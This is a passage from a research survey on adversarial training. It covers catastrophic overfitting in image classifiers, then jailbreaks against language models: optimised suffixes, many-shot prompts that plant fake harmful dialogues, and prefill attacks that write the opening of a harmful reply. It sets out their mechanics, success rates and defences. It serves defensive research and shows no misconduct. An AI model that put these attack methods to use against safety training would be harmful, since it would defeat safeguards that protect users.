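Without a random start, every FGSM example lies at the edge of the ball. Training lowers the loss there, but in a flexible network the loss can still rise somewhere between the original image and the edge. The decision boundary then bends, leaving a pocket of misclassified points between the original image and the edge point, both of which are classified correctly. The full FGSM step skips this pocket, so training on FGSM examples does not correct it, which helps explain why collapsed models rarely recover.

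An invented example puts numbers on this. Let k be the fraction of the full step taken, and let the model's score for the correct class, minus its highest score for any other class, be

$$s(k)=1-6k+6k^2$$

The model is right when the score s is positive. The score is 1 for the original image and 1 again after the full step. Its slope at the start is −6, so a straight line would put it at −5 after the full step, a clear error. The model is actually wrong only for smaller steps, between about k = 0.21 and k = 0.79, where k is the fraction of the full step taken. If ε is 8/255, that range is about 1.7/255 to 6.3/255.

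This is consistent with the nesting proof, because the model was never robust over the whole ball. The image's margin is at most 1.7/255, so it counts as a failure at 8/255 even though the full FGSM step doesn't fool the model. Accuracy at one exact step length can rise with the length, but robust accuracy can't because it also covers every shorter step. Kim and colleagues' collapsed models had almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, so they had almost none to carry over to weaker attacks.

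However, the collapse may not start with the pocket. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli restarted training from epoch 12 and tested the model batch by batch. PGD accuracy began to fall after batch 140 and reached zero by batch 392. During that time, accuracy at 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM step rose to almost the same level, so the FGSM direction had become harmless at every length. Accuracy at 20% started to fall only after batch 392. Kim and colleagues saw errors along the FGSM direction increase as PGD accuracy fell, but their random starts may have changed the order of events.

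### Checking the points in between

Kim and colleagues' remedy keeps the FGSM direction but checks several evenly spaced points along it. The model trains on the nearest point that it misclassifies, or on the full step if it gets them all right. In the invented example, checking four points would select a quarter of the full step, where the score is −0.125. These are their results on CIFAR-10, with all attacks at 8/255:

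| Training attack | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step with a random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 hours |
| One step, checking three points | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 hours |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 hours |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 hours |

The remedy changes only the length of the perturbation, so the result supports Kim and colleagues' view that the problem was the fixed length rather than the direction. To test whether shorter perturbations on average would be enough, they gave every image in each epoch the average length their method had used in that epoch, and the collapse returned. A curriculum that applies one ε to all images may therefore fail to prevent catastrophic overfitting, even if it starts with a small ε.

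Images also differ in how easily they cause the collapse. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) deliberately caused a collapse by training with one-step attacks that used a step of 14/255 in a ball of radius 8/255. The loss first became distorted around the images with the largest gradients, peaking in the middle of the ball. When they gave such images shorter steps and the others longer ones, training stayed stable, even though the average step was 10.8/255 instead of the usual 8/255.

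Choosing a step length for each image is not always enough. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates how far away the decision boundary is and moves just past it. This model also lost its robustness, but more slowly, between about epochs 36 and 65. The attack's steps became too short to cause errors. No pocket formed, and longer steps remained more damaging than shorter ones. In both collapses, the training attack stopped finding errors that still existed inside the ball.

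Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested three proposed causes of the collapse: perturbations that are too large, that don't cover the interior of the ball, or that vary too little. None fully explained it. For example, training remained stable when they took perturbations made with a shorter step and a random start and enlarged them to the overall size of FGSM's, so size alone cannot be the cause and direction also matters.

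### Straightening the loss

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that a random first step does not prevent the collapse. If one step fails because the loss is curved, making the loss straighter should help, so they proposed a penalty that keeps the gradient at an image aligned with the gradient at a random point nearby.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) penalises the gap between the loss after an attack step and the loss that a linear approximation predicts. In ordinary FGSM training, this gap jumped when training collapsed. With the penalty, one-step training on CIFAR-10 reached 49.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, compared with zero for FGSM training without it and 43.9% for seven-step PGD training. Under AutoAttack, the model trained with the penalty scored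 44.3% and the PGD-trained model 43.4%.

This supports the idea that a single step is enough while the loss stays nearly linear, although Li and Yu also changed the loss that the training attack maximises. The linearised model's two scores differ by five points, so even 50 steps of PGD missed some failures.

Multi-step attacks don't need the loss to be linear over the whole ball, because they recompute the gradient at each step and can change direction towards a pocket of misclassified points. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a two-step attack was enough to prevent such pockets along the FGSM direction throughout training.

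### A collapsed specialist in a transfer grid

Catastrophic overfitting can make a transfer grid misleading. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained models with FGSM steps of different lengths and tested them all with 50-step PGD at 8/255:

| Training step | Unaltered images | Test at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.2% | 20.1% |
| 3/255 | 90.7% | 33.4% |
| 5/255 | 88.2% | 36.4% |
| 6/255 | 91.9% | 0.1% |
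| 8/255 | 89.8% | 0.0% |

The specialist failed because its training attack was too weak, not because 8/255 is a bad training strength, so the 36-point lead of the model trained at 5/255 overstates how well its robustness transfers upwards. In the same study, ten-step PGD training at 8/255 reached 50.1%, although that figure is for the best version saved during training and the table shows final versions. A warning sign appears in the clean accuracies, which fall as the training step grows to 5/255, then jump by 3.7 points at 6/255, where the model collapses.

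### Drifting weights and learned triggers

Researchers have recently looked for the cause of catastrophic overfitting in the model's weights and in what the model learns from the perturbations. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved it every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

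Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust through the collapse. Along a straight line from the average weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under PGD lost 69% to 77% of its initial value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust solution.

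In finer measurements, the FGSM and PGD directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. This fits Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's finding that the FGSM direction becomes harmless before a pocket forms along it.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on validation images falls more than eight points below its best. With this reset, a one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs did not collapse in four new runs, but Pan calculates that so few runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset does not work for ordinary FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

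*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern in the input that makes a model give a particular answer. FGSM uses an image's correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A model that learns to use this information can classify FGSM examples correctly without becoming robust. This would explain why Kim and colleagues' collapsed models classified FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images.

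Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations from collapsed models share patterns within each class. At 16/255, their one-step training ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and zero under PGD. When they added a term to the loss that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class, the final model scored 34.0% under ten-step PGD. Preventing the collapse by interfering with the patterns is stronger evidence that they contribute to it than their presence alone. Fine-tuning a collapsed model on unaltered images helped briefly, but the collapse recurred.

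*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed model has lost almost all the features that several classes share, which would fit the model relying on class-specific patterns. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a method that prevents the collapse at 8/255 without random noise, by adapting the norm used for the one-step attack. This agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that randomness is not what matters.

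These explanations are compatible, since they describe different aspects of a collapsing model, namely its decision boundary, weights and learned features. They don't yet explain why one run collapses and another with the same settings doesn't. In Pan's experiments, adding measurements during training changed which runs collapsed, because it altered the sequence of random numbers.

### Weak tests of image models

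A test attack can also miss the worst case. After the collapse in Pan's experiments, robust accuracy was 86% under PGD with three steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD broke the model. Shaeiri and colleagues' re-test at ε = 0.5 showed that the problem is not limited to one-step training.

A weak attack can still help detect that a model has collapsed. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) measured how far a multi-step attack moves each image and found that this distance drops sharply as a model collapses. A two-step version could detect the drop even though it fooled the model only 16% of the time.

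### Search effort and suffix length

For language models, the comparable risk is that the suffix search stops too early. The search replaces at most one token per step, and Fu and colleagues did not give longer suffixes more steps. The 500 steps used in testing could therefore change each token about 100 times on average in a 5-token suffix, but only about four times in a 120-token one. The 150 steps used in training could change each token an average of 30 times in a 5-token suffix and three times in a 50-token one.

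The long suffixes may therefore have been further from the worst case than the short ones. This is an inference from the settings, not a finding of Fu and colleagues. If it is right, the low success rates at 100 and 120 tokens overstate upward transfer. Training on long suffixes may also be more useful than it appeared, because the training examples were weaker than they could have been.

Other experiments show that this problem can occur. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that, with a fixed number of search steps, longer suffixes reached worse objective values on average, and the success rate rose and then fell with length. More search would not necessarily help. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), lengthening a suffix meant to work on many prompts made it less successful on new prompts, possibly because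 it had overfitted to those used in the search.

Fu and colleagues' results suggest that search effort is only part of the explanation. The same search often found long suffixes that worked against the Vicuna-13B trained on 5-token suffixes. On Llama-3-8B, 120-token suffixes succeeded more often than 5-token ones against Circuit Breakers, but less often against the model trained on 30-token suffixes. If the search were simply worse at long lengths, it should have done worse in both cases. But each defence may make the search harder in its own way, so these comparisons cannot rule out long suffixes that would work but that the search missed.

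A deliberately harmless test gives an idea of how much extra search a trained model can require. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, trained language models never to write the word "purple", then searched for suffixes that made them write it. These are the figures for one of their models:

| Model version | Suffix length in tokens | Search steps |
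|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 20 | 100 |
| After training to avoid the word | at least 100 | more than 500 |
| After further training on adversarial suffixes | 300 | 2,300 |

A test that stopped at 500 steps would probably have missed the last version's failure. Suffix length and search steps increased together, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. Defences trained on fixed attacks have often failed against attacks adapted to them. Here, the retrained models resisted every suffix made for their earlier versions, but they resisted at most 8.7% of attempts with suffixes made for the retrained versions.

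A suffix-length grid would be easier to interpret if it showed success rates after different amounts of search at each length. If the rate is still rising when the search ends, the model is less robust than the grid suggests. The grid is more reliable if the rate has levelled off, but the search may still have got stuck and missed a better suffix.

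## Whether training stops failure at greater lengths or only delays it

When a long suffix fails against a trained model, the model may be robust or the search may have stopped too early. Two other attacks avoid this uncertainty because they can be lengthened without a search. An attacker can put more examples of bad behaviour into the prompt, or write more of a harmful answer into the model's reply before the model continues it. Both attacks generally get stronger with length, so they test more clearly whether training removes a weakness or only raises the length at which the model fails.

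### Hundreds of planted examples

Many-shot jailbreaking turns in-context learning against the model. The attacker writes a fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the question they want answered. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tried this on Claude 2.0 and other models of the time. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to two kinds of request at these rates:

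| Examples in the prompt | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.4% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 18.4% | 36.7% | 51.2% | 72.7% |
| Violence and hate | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 3.9% | 13.7% | 28.9% | 39.1% |

A test with eight or fewer examples would have missed the problem almost completely. The longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens. They became possible only when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, which had been around 4,000 tokens in early 2023.

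*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that its baseline models still gave more harmful answers as the number of examples rose from 0 to 256. It also notes that a model confused by a very long prompt may repeat harmful text from the examples without answering the actual question, and a judge that looks only for harmful content will count this as a successful attack.

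### Intercept and exponent

A success rate of zero can hide large changes in how close a model is to failing. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, and took its negative logarithm. This number is zero when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many questions, it follows a power law in the number of examples n:

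$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P(n)] = C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the harmful answer becomes more likely. If K is zero, the relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The line's intercept, its height at one example, is log C, and the exponent α gives its steepness. K is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses.

(Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the likelihood of a harmful answer with no examples, although the formula is infinite at n = 0. They also give a version that replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is a constant. It stays finite at zero and fits small counts well.)

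With K at zero, the number of examples needed to bring the curve down to some level ℓ is

$$n=\left(\frac{C}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Doubling C therefore multiplies the number of examples by 2 to the power 1/α, which is four when α is 0.5. An invented case shows what this means for a defence. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 1% after one example, so that C is 4.6, and α is 0.5. The rows below change one feature of the curve at a time, and treat the average as if it applied to a single answer:

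| Curve | 1 example | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Examples needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 23% | 63% | 86% | 44 |
| C doubled | 0.01% | 5% | 40% | 75% | 177 |
| α halved | 1% | 8% | 23% | 44% | about 1,950 |
| Floor K of 2.3, same starting point | 1% | 5% | 8% | 9% | never |

Doubling C makes the model look a hundred times safer against a prompt with one example, but the attacker needs only four times as many examples to reach 50% success. Halving the exponent helps much more with long prompts, but the attack still works with enough examples. Only an exponent of zero or a high enough floor keeps the attack below 50% success at every length.

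A higher intercept may still be enough if the context window is too short to hold the extra examples. But this protection is fragile because an attacker can combine methods. When Anil and colleagues added a phrase that makes the assistant appear to have started answering, the many-shot attack became more effective at every length they tested. In the invented case, a second attack that halved C would bring the number of examples needed from 177 back down to 44.

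How long the delay lasts depends on the formula. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky, Potts and co-workers, 2024) proposes an alternative to the power law in which examples serve as evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the odds of the harmful behaviour start at 1 to 1,000 and double with each example, so they are about even after ten examples. If training lowers the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker needs about twenty. The training adds ten examples rather than multiplying the number needed by a fixed factor. In experiments, Arora and colleagues suppressed a behaviour by fine-tuning and then tried to bring it back with examples, and their formula accurately predicted when it would return. Both formulas imply that lowering the starting probability only postpones failure.

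### Training on up to ten examples

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve while training Claude models in the usual ways, with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and separately with reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for them. Both methods raised the intercept but did not lower the exponent, so each additional example still helped the attacker by the same proportion as before.

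They then trained on the attack itself, using fine-tuning prompts with one to ten examples, in every combination of harmful and harmless questions and answers, always followed by a harmless reply. They tested the model with one to 30 examples. Again the intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same. The result was similar when they added attacks of up to ten examples to the reinforcement learning of a smaller Claude 2.0 model. Raising the share of such attacks to half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference, and the floor K did not change significantly during training either.

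The training removed the effect of harmless examples, since the model gave harmless answers with or without them, but it did not remove the effect of harmful examples.

These experiments are good evidence that the training did not flatten the curve between one and 30 examples, but weaker evidence about what happens beyond 30. Anil and colleagues tested ordinary models with hundreds of examples, but they tested the models trained against the attack with no more than 30, so the claim that those models would fail at several hundred is an extrapolation. The experiments also don't rule out that a different kind of training would work.

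Changes to the prompt gave mixed results at the longest length, 205 examples. Placing 20 refusals before the attack lowered its success rate on the deception requests only from 61% to 54%, while placing a warning before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) adds one fixed safety demonstration to the prompt, on the theory that many harmful examples shift a model's behaviour much as fine-tuning would. These defences do not change the model's weights, so their success does not show that training can achieve the same.

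### Flatter slopes in a smaller model

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reached a more hopeful conclusion; Panickssery also worked on the 2024 study. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 prompts, including attacks that ended with the assistant refusing the harmful question or answering without insults. Half of the attacks used the model's standard labels for the user and assistant, and the rest used made-up labels, since a company that hosts a model can strip the standard ones from users' text. The prompts also included ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples.

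The table gives results for new questions from two datasets used in training and for two datasets used only in tests. The slopes are for attacks with made-up labels. A negative slope means that more examples make the harmful answer more likely. The last two columns give the share of replies that an AI judge found acceptable under the longest attacks with standard labels. These attacks had 48 examples, except for one dataset, where they had 28.

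| Test data | Slope before | Slope after | Acceptable before | Acceptable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, used in training | −0.022 | −0.013 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second set | −0.003 | +0.003 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, third set | −0.007 | +0.001 | 79% | 96% |
| Insults, used in training | −0.013 | +0.005 | 4% | 100% |

The slopes flattened in every case, and on three datasets more examples no longer helped the attacker. This contradicts the finding that fine-tuning changes only the intercept.

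Ackerman and Panickssery's results do not show that the training holds at greater lengths, because they tested no lengths above the trained range. They trained on 8 to 49 examples for harmful questions and 8 to 65 for insults, then tested on 0 to 48. Their two new sets of questions test transfer to other content, not to greater lengths.

Their results below the trained range are useful because few studies of language models test attacks shorter than those used in training. With no examples, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the original, and the small differences were not statistically significant. With four examples, acceptable replies to the insult attack rose from 58% to 98%. The largest drop was five points, on the third set of harmful questions, and it could easily be chance. Training on 8 or more examples therefore seems not to have weakened the model against shorter attacks.

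On the first dataset, where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 examples. They could not test this because that many examples would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the model's context window. The projection is sensitive to small errors. The logarithm of the measured value was 0.03 at 48 examples with standard labels, and failures seem to begin near zero. If the slope of −0.011 is per doubling of the number of examples, which is consistent with their estimate, the curve reaches zero after 2.7 doublings, at about 320 examples. The stated uncertainty in the slope alone widens this to between 240 and 480. A bend in the curve above 48 examples would make these estimates wrong.

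The training had few side effects. On OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that look harmful, the fine-tuned model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than the original model and refused truly harmful ones at least as often as the original did. It could still learn a new task from examples. In long ordinary conversations, however, AI judges preferred the original model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied ordinary conversations in training would fix this.

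They attribute the flatter slopes to the made-up labels. Without those labels, their fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. Their 8-billion-parameter model may also be easier to protect than a larger one, since Anil and colleagues found that larger models learn faster from examples and have larger exponents.

The numbers of examples may matter too. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within the trained range. But the labels, the model or some other part of the training probably accounts for at least some of the disagreement, because Anil and colleagues found about the same exponent from one to 30 examples, which includes the lengths they trained on. If their training had worked up to ten examples and failed only after that, the curve should have been flat up to ten and then turned down.

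### Harmful words already in the reply

A prefill attack lengthens a different part of the conversation, the model's reply. The attacker writes the opening of the reply, and the model continues from there. Anyone running an open model can do this. The prefill depth is the number of tokens the attacker writes.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why this works. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. Openings like these greatly reduce harmful replies even in the corresponding base model, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize,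 but I cannot".

A harmful reply can be very unlikely overall even if only its first token is unlikely. If h₁ is that token and the rest of the reply is h₂, then

$$P(h)=P(h_1)\,P(h_2\mid h_1)$$

Training can bring the left side to zero by making the first factor zero and leaving the second at one. An attacker who supplies h₁ then gets the rest of the harmful reply. Ordinary training does little to teach the model more than this. Human-written examples do not begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses from the start almost never reaches the later part of a harmful reply, so it receives no penalty there.

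Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples themselves. They took 256 harmful requests with harmful answers, cut each answer off, and trained the model to refuse from that point. Half the time the cut came before the first token, and otherwise at a random depth from 1 to 100 tokens. They also trained on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. Attack success rates fell sharply:

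| Prefill depth in tokens | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

All four test depths lie inside the trained range, so the table says nothing about deeper attacks.

Some training on harmful openings seems to be necessary, though it need not cover every depth. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used openings of only 20 to 25 tokens. On Llama-3-8B, prefill attacks succeeded 82.7% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 3.0% of the time when such openings were added to the training. Over-refusal also fell, from 39.5% to 20.0%. The paper's stronger method also disrupts the model's internal refusal signals during training. With that method, 0.4% of prefill attacks succeeded when training included the harmful openings, and 83.7% when it did not. These results give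 one score per model, so they do not show how protection changes with depth.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured attack success at several depths, from 5 to 25 tokens, for a method designed against attacks in the prompt. The method reduced average attack success across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama-3-8B still failed 83.5% to 87.5% of the time.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that every recent open model it tested was still vulnerable to these attacks. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) found that, after standard fine-tuning, starting the model's response with a short affirmative phrase raised average attack success by 59 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B and 40 for Llama-3.1-8B.

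### From 100 tokens to 2,500

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much greater depths in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens. They then gave other models the first part of each answer and checked whether those models refused within the next 50 tokens. A 25-token prefill was enough to lower the refusal rate from almost 100% to below 10% in models without additional protection.

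Recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues introduced helped at shallow depths, but its effect declined steadily as depth increased. At 500 tokens, five times the greatest training depth, the trained models refused about 40% of the time on average, compared with a near-zero rate for the untreated models. Part of the protection therefore carries over to greater depths, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training merely moves the failure point deeper.

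Their own defences use the assistant header, the special tokens that mark the start of a chat model's reply. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse immediately after these tokens. Inserting them again in the middle of a harmful reply often makes the model refuse there too, with no further training. A second version feeds the model's internal activations at the header to a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum, and stops the reply if the probe flags it as harmful.

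These are the refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B at 500 tokens, averaged here over the paper's four sets of harmful requests. A stop by the probe or a separate safety model counts as a refusal.

| Defence | Reply depths used in its training | Refusal at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | None beyond the model's own training | 0.4% |
| Recovery training | Within the first 100 tokens | 55.6% |
| Inserting the header again | No further training | 87% |
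| Llama Guard 4, a separate safety model | Not reported | 93.4% |
| Asking the model to judge its own reply | No further training | 97.0% |
| Probe at the header | Every 25 tokens, up to 500 | 99.9% |

Across the models that Zhang and colleagues could probe, the probe stayed near 100% up to 2,500 tokens, five times the greatest depth it was trained on. Inserting the header also worked well at large depths when the model already had strong refusal training. The researchers could not probe Claude Sonnet 4 because its activations are not public. Its refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15% at large depths, but inserting the header brought it back to at least 90%.

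The probe's near-perfect score might come partly from recognising one model's style, because the harmful replies used to train and test it both came from a jailbroken GPT model. Other tests make this unlikely to be the main explanation. When adversarial prompts made Gemma-2-9B write its own harmful replies, the probe reduced the attacks' average success rate from 76.5% to 2.0%. It also wrongly flagged only 0.4% of replies on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words. That figure covers only the errors the probe adds, since the probe can stop replies but cannot undo the model's existing refusals.

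*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) partly explains why a probe keeps working at depths where the model no longer refuses. Under a prefill attack, models represented the request as harmful just as strongly as when they refused it, but that representation did not lead to a refusal. Preventing the early part of the reply from drawing on the prefilled text restored refusal in a further 21% of cases.

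However, not every probe works at every length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained one type of probe on long texts and got an error of 2.4%, but this raised training costs 22-fold. Better-designed probes trained only on short texts did almost as well; one had an error of 2.5%. The header probe always reads a single position, however long the reply is, which may help explain why it keeps working at greater depths.

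### What makes suffix length different

Suffix training seems to carry over to greater lengths better than training against planted examples or prefills. Models that Fu and colleagues trained on 20-token suffixes resisted most suffixes six times as long, but the planted-example attack that Anil and colleagues studied kept getting stronger up to three times the number of examples used in training. The suffixes went further beyond their training length, so relative length cannot explain why training worked less well against planted examples.

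A more likely explanation is that added length has different effects in different attacks. A suffix is usually meant to make the model begin with an affirmative phrase. More tokens give the search more ways to achieve this, but every suffix has to get past the same opening refusal, so training that strengthens this refusal can protect against suffixes of many lengths. A prefill skips the opening refusal, and each extra token takes the model further into a harmful answer. Each extra planted example adds evidence that the assistant in this conversation answers harmful questions. In both cases, added length strengthens the attack even if the attacker does not optimise the added text.

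These attacks also exploit more useful abilities. People want a model to learn from examples and continue a text coherently, but few need it to respond to a string of odd tokens. Anil and colleagues suspect that the mechanism behind many-shot jailbreaking also supports ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to remove without damaging that learning. Ackerman and Panickssery's model kept its ability to learn from examples, so the vulnerability and the ability can be separated to some extent, at least on the one task they tested.

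This comparison weakens the link between the suffix theorem and the suffix experiments. The theorem covers extra in-context examples, which resemble a many-shot prompt more than a string of searched tokens. They differ from a many-shot prompt because the theorem's attacker alters the inputs of correctly labelled examples instead of showing bad behaviour. Even so, the many-shot results from 2024 are a reason not to assume that the theorem applies to every attack made of examples.

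Differences in measurement may exaggerate the contrast. Fu and colleagues counted successful attacks, while Anil and colleagues tracked the probability of a harmful answer, even when it was far too low for the model to give one. A model that refuses 94% of suffix attacks at every tested length could still become slowly more likely to give a harmful answer as the suffixes get longer. Nobody has measured that probability in the suffix-trained models.

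The kind of length an attack adds also cannot explain why results differ between attacks that add the same kind. Anil and colleagues varied the number of examples, as did Ackerman and Panickssery, but the two groups reached opposite conclusions about the exponent. At a prefill depth of 500 tokens, recovery training and the header probe gave very different results on the same model. How far protection extends depends on what the defence learns as well as what the attacker adds.

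## Whether attack strength is a single scale

Any rule about which strengths to train on assumes that attacks can be ordered from weak to strong. For pixel changes measured in one norm, ε provides that order. A scale that also covered different attack methods and positions would have to rank attacks the same way on every model, so no model that resists a stronger attack should fail against a weaker one. Both language models and image classifiers violate this condition, although it holds well within some families of attack.

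### Three attacks on text classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested how robustness to one text attack carries over to others. They used two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). In most experiments, they turned these models into classifiers that choose between two labels, for example to decide whether an email is spam or which of two AI conversations is less harmful. An attack succeeds if it changes an answer that was correct. Using classifiers means that no judge is needed to decide whether an attack succeeded. It also allows a fair comparison with very small models, which can't answer open-ended requests well.

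All three attacks add tokens to the end of the prompt. RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time until a set works or the budget runs out. GCG optimises ten tokens for each prompt. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven best candidates at each step. Howe and colleagues gave BEAST less search than its designers did, which made it weaker than GCG even though its suffixes are longer. Ranking these two attacks by suffix length would therefore put them in the wrong order. RandomToken and GCG search the same set of ten-token suffixes and differ only in how well they do it.

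In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 examples using the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered text. Attacked examples made up 20% of the training examples in the first round and 80% from the fourth round on. The researchers lengthened the GCG search from 8 steps to 64 during training, because a search of fixed length almost stopped finding failures in later rounds. The largest models trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, which kept computation similar across model sizes.

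On several tasks, five rounds of training reduced GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed level or rose.

### More search and different search

The results for other attacks depend on what changes between training and testing:

| Training attack | Test attack | Small models | Large models |
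|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Robustness carries over | Robustness carries over |
| GCG | BEAST | Robustness carries over | Robustness carries over |
| RandomToken | GCG | Success falls from above 95% to below 75% | Smaller improvement |
| GCG at the end | GCG near the end | Slow improvement or a plateau | Most robustness carries over |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | No reliable transfer | No reliable transfer |

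The first row covers transfer from less search effort to more. Within one attack, search effort does rank strength, because an attacker who runs 128 steps and keeps any success along the way does at least as well as one who stops at 64. However, the test covers only one doubling of search effort, and attack success kept rising smoothly with more search, even against the trained models.

Robustness to BEAST improved in proportion to robustness to GCG, with no sign of levelling off. The models can't have achieved this just by ignoring the last ten tokens, since BEAST adds 25.

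Training on random tokens was much less useful against GCG, whose success rate fell from at least 95% to just below 75%, which is still high. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on simple cues, so seeing some unexpected suffixes is enough to help them. Larger models already resisted GCG better and needed harder examples to improve. Both attacks search the same set of suffixes, so this gap comes from how well they search, not from the size or kind of change allowed.

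### The same ten tokens in another place

To test position, Howe and colleagues still used GCG with ten tokens but changed where the tokens went. One version inserted them 90% of the way through the part of the prompt that varies between examples. On the spam task, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness against this version, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. The other version put the tokens at the start, and no model reliably resisted it.

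Moving the attack tokens can therefore defeat a defence, even when the attack's length and method stay the same. Larger models coped better when the tokens moved a little, but not when they moved to the start. Size isn't the only factor, because the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 resisted the inserted tokens on the spam task but not on the harder task of judging harmlessness. The result for tokens at the start is less certain, because that attack took a lot of compute and the researchers ran it with only one random seed.

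### Computation as a common unit

Computation might seem a better measure of strength than length, because it applies to any automated attack. For a single attack on a single model, Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly with it. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds, where ρ is the success rate and κ is the attacker's computation:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

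The slope a shows how quickly extra computation helps. If two attacks have different slopes, which one is stronger depends on the budget. Suppose one attack has odds of success of 0.01κ and another has odds of 0.1√κ. With one unit of computation, they succeed about 1% and 9% of the time. They are equally likely to succeed at 100 units, and at 10,000 units the first succeeds about 99% of the time and the second about 91%.

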